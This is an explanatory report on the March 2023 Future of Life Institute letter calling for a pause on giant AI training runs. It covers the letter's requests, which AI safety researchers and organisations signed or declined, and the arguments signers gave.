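# Which AI safety researchers signed the March 2023 pause letter, which declined, and why

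## What the letter asked for and how it came out

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), generally known as the pause letter, is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. AI safety researchers, who do technical or policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, were divided: some signed, some publicly refused, and others kept quiet. Much of their disagreement was over particular phrases in the two-page text.

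### FLI, GPT-4 and the labs of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, says in *Our mission* that it aims to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from very large risks. It does this through policy advocacy, public outreach, research grants and conferences, and it works on nuclear war and biotechnology as well as AI. Its main worry about AI is existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future.

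Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president in 2023, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was its executive director, according to FLI's PDF edition of the letter, made on 5 May 2023. Aguirre has since become president and chief executive and Tegmark chair, according to FLI's *Our people*. Their co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier co-founded Skype, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, one of the labs FLI was asking to stop.

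OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). OpenAI trained this language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adjusted its behaviour using human feedback. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. FLI cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. In that report, OpenAI more cautiously described GPT-4 as human-level on various exams but less capable than humans in many real-world situations.

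The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to pause training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), FLI's follow-up paper for governments, described runs that used thousands of specialised chips for months. Very few organisations could do a run on this scale. The paper also reprinted an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a group that tracks AI trends, that GPT-4 had taken roughly 700% more computing power than the next closest model, or about eight times as much. OpenAI had released no official figure.

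The frontier labs were chiefly OpenAI (funded by Microsoft), Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. Some people would have added Meta. If Cottier's estimate was about right, the ban would have affected OpenAI's next model immediately and other labs' models only once they had nearly caught up. Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post, noticed this at once. Under a copy of the Future of Life Institute's letter, one argued that OpenAI was the only lab being asked to stop work at its own frontier. Others replied that Google's public chatbot was a poor guide to what Google and DeepMind had in-house.

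### The requests, in order

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. Everyone else who signed first heard of it when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Nearly all safety researchers therefore saw only the finished text and had no chance to remove sentences they disliked.

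The letter opens by claiming that labs are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. It then asks four questions, which are whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The first two concern harms that people could already foresee from existing products, and the last two concern existential risk. FLI did not rank them, and its footnotes also mix the two kinds of concern, listing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the social harms of large language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

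The letter's mix of dangers brought in signers with quite different concerns, but it also annoyed people. By 31 March four experts whose work FLI had cited were voicing concern about the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A commenter in the LessWrong thread also pointed out that most of these dangers arise when companies deploy a model, while the letter proposed to stop training. Halting new training does little about propaganda from models already on sale, and FLI was content to leave those on sale.

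FLI went on to state in the letter that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. It then cited OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied that this point had arrived.

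The letter's central request was that all labs immediately pause, for "at least 6 months", the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Both phrases are imprecise. On the day the press picked up the letter, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that it didn't define a model's power. FLI answered in its FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That could work in principle, but GPT-4's training computation was secret, so outsiders could only have guessed where the threshold lay.

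The length of the pause is the more serious ambiguity, because FLI described it in three ways within a month. The letter asked for "at least 6 months", and the FAQ of 31 March described a pause "for 6 months". In its April policy paper, FLI wrote that it had called on labs to pause until they had protocols ensuring that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years or never happen. Somebody who thought six months too short to achieve anything and somebody who feared an open-ended ban could each find the pause they objected to in FLI's documents. One LessWrong commenter declined to sign partly because they thought it impossible to find such protocols in six months, then conceded the point when another commenter quoted the words "at least".

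FLI called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", but did not list the actors or explain how to verify the pause. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wrote, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify how quickly or which governments. For some readers, this sentence turned an appeal to a few companies into a request for state force if the appeal failed.

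During the pause, labs and independent experts were to jointly write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for a criminal conviction, and it is very demanding for software whose makers cannot explain its behaviour. In a footnote, FLI claims ample legal precedent and cites as an example the OECD's AI Principles, an intergovernmental text under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The example does not support the claim very well, because something can meet the OECD's standard and still be dangerous, as a car can.

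FLI also wanted research redirected toward making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and "aligned". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and many of the people in this report work on it full time.

The last request, addressed to policymakers as well as developers, covered new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to mark synthetic content and trace leaked models, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. The letter gave little detail on these measures, but FLI's policy paper did so three weeks later. It recommended that companies complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power,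 and that accredited outside auditors certify high-risk systems before release. Developers of general-purpose AI would be liable for harm even without proof of negligence. If governments set up national AI labs, at least a quarter of the resources those labs offered would go to technical safety projects. FLI admitted that all this might not be achievable in six months, but argued that a pause would keep the technology from advancing further while governments worked out how to regulate it.

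FLI wrote that it was asking for a step back from the race to ever-larger models, not a pause on AI development in general. Work on smaller models could continue, as could research that did not need a training run bigger than GPT-4's, and companies could keep selling and improving their existing products. FLI's FAQ describes the request as specific and aimed at "a very small pool of actors". The objection that FLI wanted to halt AI research is therefore wrong about what the letter asked for, but the narrower worry that researchers barred from bigger runs would look for cleverer methods still applies.

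### From the invitations to the policy paper

The letter's date, 22 March, is slightly misleading, because the public first saw the letter about a week later. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a survey of early signers written for a course at MIT, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures and collected their signatures in the weeks before publication. That timing fits the public release better than 22 March, which was only eight days after GPT-4 came out.

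FLI had sent the text out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and false signatures got onto the list. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and others co-signed. Kahn's story in *Fortune*, time-stamped 6:34 that morning, US Eastern time, already counts more than 1,100 signatories. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not commented. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn it was helpful that people were starting to debate different approaches to safety, but made no commitment on the company's behalf.

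The letter is dated 22 March, but the public argument about it began on or just before 29 March. FLI published its FAQ on 31 March and the policy paper on 12 April.

Published counts of the letter's signatures vary. Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March, and *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) gave over 30,000 the same day. FLI's PDF of 5 May has 27,565, Struckman and Kupiec wrote of over 50,000 in under two months, and the letter's web page now has 31,810. Most likely, some of these figures count submissions and others count names that FLI had checked. In the week of release, FLI posted a notice saying that it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up (quoted in Gorrell, *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*).

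### Signers, decliners and non-signers

That notice means a person could sign the letter on 29 March and be missing from its list of signatures on 30 March. Anyone who relies on the list alone to work out who supported the pause will make mistakes, but they will make fewer if they separate three groups. Signers appear on the vetted version of FLI's list or have publicly confirmed signing. Decliners said publicly that they would not sign. Non-signers are absent from the list and gave no public reason.

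The list is decent evidence that a prominent person signed, because FLI said it had independently verified the names near the top. For names further down, a person's own statement is better evidence.

Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, mostly to the first hundred signers with public addresses and the rest to early signers at MIT. They got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Benjamin Rosman, who works on AI and robotics in Johannesburg, decided that on average the text matched what he believed. The sample is small, the people in it chose to answer, and few of them were safety researchers,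 so the proportions may not hold for the safety community. But the basic finding that people sign open letters they only partly agree with should still apply there. FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that people do this.

Declining to sign is just as poor a guide to what someone thought of a pause. One commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that achieving a six-month pause would be pretty good, and that they would sign a narrower letter asking only for that, but not this one. This commenter seems to have been keener on the letter's central request than Vardi, who signed it.

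A name's absence from the list doesn't show what that person thought of the letter. Some probably disagreed with it, but others were never invited, worked at a lab where signing would have been awkward, meant to sign and forgot, or signed while FLI had the display of names switched off. In April 2023 FLI cited an estimate of about 100 full-time AI safety researchers worldwide, which it thought was probably low. In a field that small, counting a couple of dozen silent people as opponents would be enough to reverse a majority.

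## Who signed, organization by organization

The best single record of the signers is the Future of Life Institute (FLI) PDF of 5 May 2023, because FLI had started vetting names by then. It lists about 110 people as a sample of the most prominent signers. On a generous count, around 25 of them work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Seven of those 25 are founders or staff of FLI, which leaves fewer than twenty from the rest of the field.

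Many more safety researchers than that probably signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the sample for prominence, so a research assistant at a small nonprofit would not be in it, even if the signature was genuine. On the letter's website, FLI describes people as "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed. For less famous people who made no public declaration, the main evidence is early copies of the list, made before FLI had finished vetting.

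### The confirmed signers

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, signed, as did its executive director, Mark Nitzberg. Russell's signature was never much in doubt, since FLI had consulted him on the text. The same was true of Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and whose institute, Mila, announced that he had signed. Mila's president, Valérie Pisano, and its director of applied research, Gaétan Marceau Caron, signed too.

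The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has more people in the PDF than any other organisation except FLI. They are Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed there as its executive director; Shahar Avin, a researcher; Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the centre; José Hernández-Orallo, who is also a professor in Valencia; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI.

Several heads of small alignment organisations signed. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest groups working on alignment. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. Andrew Critch and Nick Hay had co-founded the start-up Encultured AI, and Critch had also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers.

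The other confirmed signatories include Vincent Conitzer, who directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that humans can control advanced AI at all, also signed, as did Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The PDF also lists three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar.

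Apart from the three from DeepMind, nearly all of these people run an organization or hold a senior academic post. This follows from how FLI picked the sample, so the PDF can't be used to tell whether their staff agreed with them.

### Names that rest on early copies

Someone posted a much longer copy of the Future of Life Institute's signatory list to a Google Groups mailing list while FLI's notice about pausing the display of signatures was still up. By a rough count, this copy includes another fifty people whose entries suggest safety work.

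Some of the signatories are well known in the field. Anders Sandberg was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group led by Nick Bostrom. Elizabeth Seger, Emma Bluemke and Jide Alaga gave their employer as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research nonprofit. Jaime Sevilla directed Epoch. Richard Korzekwa directed AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers and studies the pace of AI progress. Harlan Stewart, a research assistant there, is also on the copy. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, was leaning towards signing in the first days but had not yet done so. Lewis Hammond was acting executive director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and people.

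David Krueger ran an alignment group at Cambridge. Michael K. Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford, and FLI cited one of his papers in the letter's first footnote. David Dalrymple was at Protocol Labs, a software company, and Nora Ammann led a programme that brings biologists and social scientists into alignment research. Jeffrey Ladish described himself only as a security researcher. Ian Hogarth, an investor, is listed as co-author of the *State of AI Report*. If the entry is genuine, he signed about three months before the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce in June 2023.

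Most of these entries are probably genuine. Struckman and Kupiec's survey quoted seven people who are on the early copy but missing from FLI's PDF, including Phillip Isola of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, and all seven answered as signers. Forgers also seem to prefer famous names, and there seems to be little reason to forge the signature of a research assistant at AI Impacts.

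But the copy also has plain errors. It describes Elias Sundqvist as a retired senator with a Stanford doctorate and a seat on an academy's board, which repeats word for word the much earlier entry for Timothy Wirth, who really was a US senator. Several people appear twice. A second early copy, in Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News*, also lists Krueger, Bluemke and Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI. That makes a copying error less likely for those three, but both copies came from the same web page, so a forged name could easily appear in both. Most of the fifty probably did sign, though any particular one of them might not have.

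### The table

Names after "early copy" rest only on the unvetted list, and the other signers are in FLI's PDF. The last column covers the non-signers.

| Organisation | Signers | Public decliners | No statement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Mark Nitzberg; early copy: Rachel Freedman | None found | Other staff |
| Mila | Yoshua Bengio, Valérie Pisano, Gaétan Marceau Caron; early copy: Benjamin Prud'homme, Alan Chan | None found | Other staff |
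| CSER, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Huw Price, José Hernández-Orallo, Jaan Tallinn; early copy: John Burden, Matthijs Maas | None found | Other staff |
| MIRI | Nate Soares; early copy: Brian Atkins | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Other staff |
| Conjecture | Connor Leahy; early copy: Andrea Miotti, Olivia Jimenez, Kip Parker | None found | Other staff |
| Encultured AI | Andrew Critch, Nick Hay | None found | Other staff |
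| BERI | Andrew Critch; early copy: Sawyer Bernath, Robert Klassert | None found | Other staff |
| DeepMind | Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar | None found | Most safety staff |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Early copy: Anders Sandberg | None found | Other staff |
| GovAI | Early copy: Elizabeth Seger, Emma Bluemke, Jide Alaga | None found | Other staff |
| Epoch | Early copy: Jaime Sevilla | None found, but Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil criticised the letter | Other staff |
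| AI Impacts | Early copy: Richard Korzekwa, Harlan Stewart | None found | Other staff |
| LessWrong | Early copy: James Babcock | Ben Pace | Other staff |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Early copy: Lewis Hammond | None found | Other staff |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Early copy: Anna Salamon | None found | Other staff |
| FAR AI | Early copy: Joseph Miller | None found | Other staff |
| SaferAI | Early copy: Simeon Campos | None found | Other staff |
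| Other universities and independents | Vincent Conitzer, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy, Steve Omohundro; early copy: David Krueger, Michael K. Cohen, David Dalrymple, Jeffrey Ladish, Nora Ammann, Ian Hogarth | Jessica Taylor | Not countable |
| Alignment Research Center | None listed | None found | All staff |
| Redwood Research | None listed | None found | All staff |
| Center for AI Safety | None listed | None found | All staff |
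| Open Philanthropy | None listed | None found | All staff |

The column of decliners is probably incomplete. FLI collected the signatures in one place, but the public refusals are scattered across blogs, Twitter and comment threads, and most people who decide not to sign a letter never mention it.

### Three organisations that divided

MIRI's two best-known figures made opposite choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, refused to sign and argued in *TIME* that the letter asked for far too little. He wanted to stop AI development for much longer than FLI did, so his refusal was not opposition to a pause. Soares also thought the letter fell well short and preferred Yudkowsky's article, but he signed because the letter was a step in the right direction. The two men seem to have had much the same view of AI but different views about when to sign a public statement.

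At LessWrong, the disagreement was more about the letter's wording. James Babcock, an engineer there, is listed as a signatory on the early copy and said publicly that people should have called for a slowdown sooner. Ben Pace, also on the team, liked the idea of a pause too but declined to sign, mostly because of what the letter said about governments.

Epoch's split is harder to pin down, though it appears to be the only one of the three that was about the pause itself. The early copy lists Sevilla as director. Matthew Barnett criticised the letter in detail within days and thought it might do net harm, and Ege Erdil doubted that pausing would reduce the risk. Both men did research for Epoch. Barnett was there by September 2023, when he took part in an online debate about pausing in a personal capacity, but it is less clear whether he was already on the staff in the week of the letter. Neither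 he nor Erdil is strictly a decliner, since arguing against a letter is slightly different from announcing that you won't sign it, but clearly neither supported it.

Sevilla's name is on the letter as director, but two of the organisation's researchers attacked it, so the most senior signature is not a reliable guide to an organisation's position. Sevilla later said that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, so his entry, if genuine, is only good evidence of what he thought in March 2023.

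### Four organisations with nobody on the list

Nobody in FLI's PDF or on the early copy names the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) or Open Philanthropy as an employer. All four are important safety organisations. ARC had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, Redwood does technical alignment work in Berkeley, CAIS does research and advocacy in San Francisco, and Open Philanthropy was the field's largest funder.

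This is weaker evidence than it looks because signers typed in their own affiliations, and many left the field empty or, like Ladish, wrote only a job title. A search by employer would miss an ARC researcher who signed as "AI researcher". People also kept signing for weeks after the early copy, and FLI's PDF names fewer than one in 200 of those who had signed by May.

The absence of all four is still a little surprising. In the letter's first footnote, FLI cited a paper by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and another by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of CAIS, so it knew and respected their work. FLI sent hundreds of personal invitations, and it would be odd if it had skipped these organisations entirely. Most likely, some of their staff were invited and didn't sign. But nobody has published the list of invitations, so this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why they didn't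 sign.

Some later evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy did not oppose a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, a later 2023 essay, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and he did not think adequate protections could be ready in that time. He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now, through a global halt backed by regulation. He was less sure that a "partial pause" was a good idea. FLI's pause was quite partial, so someone with Karnofsky's views could have wanted a far bigger pause than the letter's and still not signed.

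The Center for AI Safety published its own statement in May 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signers included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, neither of whom is among the pause letter's listed signers. The statement was probably easier to sign because it contained no call to stop any work.

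### Whether any organisation signed as a body

No organisation signed the letter, as far as the published names show. The signers in FLI's PDF are all individuals, and the PDF lists their employers to identify them.

Mila came closest to signing as an organisation. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, and its president both signed, but Mila itself did not, and its announcement was only about Bengio's signature. At a few smaller organisations, so many people signed that the difference between staff signing and the organisation signing hardly matters in practice. The early copy of the list includes Leahy and three of his staff at Conjecture. It also includes Nico Miailhe, the president of a policy nonprofit called the Future Society, and at least five of his colleagues.

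No frontier lab endorsed FLI's letter in 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covers the statement, which 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. The signatories asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI development later, without calling for an immediate pause.

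### Academics, nonprofit staff and company staff

About six in ten of the people in FLI's PDF are professors or other university academics. Many have nothing to do with AI safety, and some have nothing to do with AI. They include a professor of molecular evolution, an emeritus chair of chemical engineering and several physicists. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had not signed, wrote at the time in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of his friends and colleagues had, including people who probably agreed with each other about little else.

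Among academic safety researchers, support seems to have extended well beyond professors. The early copy lists doctoral students from Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford, Mila, Carnegie Mellon and New York University who work on alignment or close to it. This doesn't show that academics were keener on a pause than other people in the field, because FLI's leaders were professors and presumably began their invitations with people they knew. Academics also risked less by signing, since no university was going to train a model bigger than GPT-4 or object to someone asking OpenAI to stop.

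Nonprofit staff are also well represented, but unevenly. Policy and forecasting groups such as GovAI, AI Impacts and the Future Society have several names each, most of them on the early copy only. Fewer names come from the nonprofits that did hands-on technical work with large language models. FAR AI has one research engineer on that copy, and ARC and Redwood have nobody. With so few organisations, this difference could easily be chance. It could also reflect closer ties with the labs. ARC, for example, needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the company's models.

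The company staff who signed divide sharply by company size. Conjecture and Encultured AI were small firms whose founders had started them because they were worried about AI, and neither was close to training a successor to GPT-4. At the frontier labs, three safety researchers are confirmed to have signed, all at DeepMind. Nobody on either version of the list gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

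We can't say what share of the field signed, because nobody has a reliable figure for either how many people worked on AI safety in March 2023 or how many of them FLI invited. The confirmed names and the early copy together give roughly 75 people, and FLI cited an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers. This doesn't mean three-quarters of the field signed, because the 75 include students, policy staff, managers and FLI's own people, most of whom would not be in the 100.

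## The case for signing

The signers who explained themselves gave four main reasons. A pause would give safety research and regulation time to catch up with the technology. A public call for a pause would help any company that wanted to slow down but was afraid of its rivals. Arranging a short pause would be practice for a longer one, in case the world ever needed it. And a letter with enough well-known names would show the public and other researchers how worried people in the field had become.

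Few signers expected a pause, so it mattered that all but the first of these reasons could still do some good if the labs carried on training. Jaan Tallinn was more hopeful than most. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put both the chance that the letter would lead to a pause and the chance that it wouldn't in double digits.

### Time to catch up

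Stuart Russell mainly wanted to give governments time to regulate AI. In an interview quoted by Sharma (2025), he said that AI was moving very fast while governments tend to move very slowly, and that a pause was needed "so that, in a sense, regulation can catch up". He spoke of pausing both the development and the release of more powerful models. In the letter he signed, FLI had only asked labs to stop training them, so he seems to have wanted a slightly broader pause.

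Stuart Russell worried that nobody knew how the models worked. In Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), he pointed out that a language model can write a mathematical proof as a Shakespearean sonnet, which is hard to explain as mixing and matching old conversations. Russell also asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4 before its release, whether the model had developed internal goals. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea", according to Struckman and Kupiec.

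Bengio also wanted time for new laws and international agreements, as he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He said he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but unexpectedly fast progress had changed his mind. He stressed fairly near-term dangers, such as people using AI for political manipulation, or a few companies and countries gaining too much power. He took the longer-term risks seriously but said he disagreed with much of what longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had written about them. Later in 2023, he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that humans could lose control of AI in the coming years, and that most AI researchers had expected something like ChatGPT's abilities to take another decade or two.

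Tallinn also had technical work in mind. He told The Cognitive Revolution that six months of living with GPT-4 would by itself teach people a lot, and that researchers had plenty to do on existing models. He mentioned researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 unsolved problems in understanding what goes on inside neural networks. He was also interested in the Alignment Research Center's tests for dangerous abilities, and wondered whether labs could run similar tests at intervals during training instead of only afterwards.

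Tallinn put the risk that a single new frontier training run would wipe out humanity at between 1% and 50%. At those odds, even a modest improvement in testing would be worth a six-month delay. When his interviewer asked what would make him comfortable with ending the pause, Tallinn said that the risk didn't have to be zero, and that he hoped the companies would look for more responsible methods once society had judged the current ones too reckless, but he didn't name a particular test or institution.

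Even some of the letter's supporters doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, was glad the letter existed but expected the pause to have very little direct effect on progress. In his view, OpenAI could keep gathering data and improving its methods, then train GPT-5 six months later with nearly six months' worth of improvements. Safety researchers would get more time with GPT-4, but they might then face a bigger jump to the next model.

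Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, explained the company's view that much alignment work goes better with the newest models, because they are easier to interact with and have abilities that older ones lack. He found this reasonable and called the choice of models a genuine dilemma.

The argument that a pause would give researchers and regulators more time is fairly weak when the pause lasts only six months. It is weaker still for regulation than for research, since few legislatures could write and pass a serious AI law by the autumn. Russell nonetheless argued in *The Guardian* that governments must step in if the big technology companies refuse to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of his article, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023).

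### Cover for a company that wants to slow down

Many signers blamed competition for the speed of AI development and thought the labs' leaders might welcome a pause. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that these leaders probably wanted to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure.

Whether a joint pause would work depends on what the labs want. Suppose OpenAI and Google would each rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone. Then each will stop if it trusts the other to stop, and a believable public promise from both is enough. But if each would most like to keep training while the other stops, both have a reason to break the promise, so somebody has to check on them and punish cheating. FLI's argument works best in the first situation. But FLI also asked in the letter for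 the pause to be verifiable and for governments to impose one if necessary, so it apparently wasn't counting on trust alone.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world but probably wouldn't pause, partly because they didn't trust their rivals to do the same. Bengio thought ChatGPT had made the problem worse by giving the less careful companies a competitive advantage. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation that would hold everyone to the same rules. At least a few lab employees did want to slow down, since Victoria Krakovna and two other DeepMind researchers signed the letter.

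A weaker argument for signing holds even if no pause follows. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A manager who wants three more months of testing before a release usually has to explain the delay to colleagues and investors. After March 2023, that manager could point to a public warning signed by Bengio and Russell, even if every other lab was still training. Reiner believed companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

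Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who also signed, didn't believe this at all. He thought that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as humans at everything, would not let a group of researchers get in the way. The news that spring fit Perilli's view better. Before Tallinn's interview, the press had reported on a leaked fundraising document in which Anthropic said it planned to raise about $5 billion and train a much larger model. Tallinn, who was an observer on Anthropic's board, told The Cognitive Revolution that he couldn't comment on whether the report was accurate, but that if it was, it was strong evidence of a massive race between the American companies that was "going to get us killed".

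The argument from cover probably applied to some individuals in the labs, but it is much less plausible for a whole company that was raising billions of dollars to build its next model.

### Practice at coordination

Zvi thought almost all of the value of a six-month pause was in the precedent it would set. He thought the biggest obstacle to coordination is often that nobody believes the others will cooperate, and that the solution is to cooperate on something small first. He counted at most four organisations that could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months. If they managed a pause in 2023 that required little sacrifice, they would have some reason to trust each other when they needed a longer one that required more. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want coordination later should start early, even if it seems too early.

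The same reasoning applies to safety testing. The Alignment Research Center tested a less capable version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI let the model use outside software less than two weeks after the release. Zvi thought the tests would have been too little and too late if GPT-4 had been really dangerous, but he still considered them a useful dress rehearsal because the next tests could be better.

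Training was also the natural thing to practise on. Tallinn compared it to enriching uranium, which takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, while the enriched material is much harder to control once it starts to spread. Only a few places could do a frontier training run, and governments could see them. Tallinn counted three leading labs in April 2023 and guessed that about a dozen could train something like GPT-5 within two years. By his figures, waiting would make an agreement harder to reach, because it would have to include a dozen companies spread around the world instead of three in the same country.

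The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, as a historical example. Biologists had halted some of their experiments over safety concerns, and at the conference they agreed on rules that let the research go ahead. Asilomar is a good precedent for scientists agreeing to pause work and then resuming it safely. But the biologists were largely pausing their own work, whereas hardly anyone who signed the letter could stop a big training run.

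This argument also explains why FLI asked for six months, which many critics thought too short to be useful. Tallinn said that the number was added to and removed from successive drafts. People finally accepted it because they thought a six-month pause would give "confidence that we can pause". FLI's staff and advisers also considered what would happen if the labs refused. A company that ignored a call for an indefinite pause could say that it would happily have agreed to six months, and asking for only six months removed that excuse.

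Tallinn also complained that the labs' leaders often talked about the need to coordinate and be careful but never said when. He said the letter was a way of asking, "how about now?"

Of the three arguments for signing that are supposed to hold even without a pause, the argument that it gives practice at coordination is weakened most if no pause happens. Zvi's version mostly fails, since labs learn to trust each other by actually stopping together. Tallinn's version holds up better, because if the labs won't stop for even six months, governments have a stronger reason to make them. But a failed attempt might just as easily convince everyone that coordination is hopeless, in which case the practice would have done harm.

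### Telling people that experts were worried

According to Tallinn, FLI's original reason for writing the letter was to create "common knowledge" that many people were worried about the AI race, meaning that everyone would know this, know that everyone else knew it, and so on. In his account, this had little to do with what a six-month pause could achieve. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the idea came up on an FLI call on 21 March. The people on the call had noticed that the journalist Ezra Klein and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were publicly worried about the race, and they knew from private conversations that many others were too, including people at the labs.

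A public letter can make researchers' private worries common knowledge, so that each knows the others share them. Imagine a hundred researchers who all fear the next model. Each expects to look foolish for saying so and takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried, so all hundred keep quiet. Private conversations help only a little, because two people who confide in each other still don't know what the rest think. As soon as a public list of names comes out, it solves this problem for everyone who reads it, whatever the labs do next.

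Max Tegmark likewise told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down AI, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said there had been a huge amount of pent-up anxiety about AI, but people feared being "branded Luddite scaremongers" if they talked about it.

Tegmark and Tallinn probably had this goal from the start, along with some hope of a real pause. Tegmark said this in September 2023, when it was clear that the labs hadn't paused, so he may have been claiming a more modest goal in hindsight. The Future of Life Institute had written in March that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. But Tallinn was already talking about common knowledge in April, when he still thought a pause was quite possible and had no failure to explain away.

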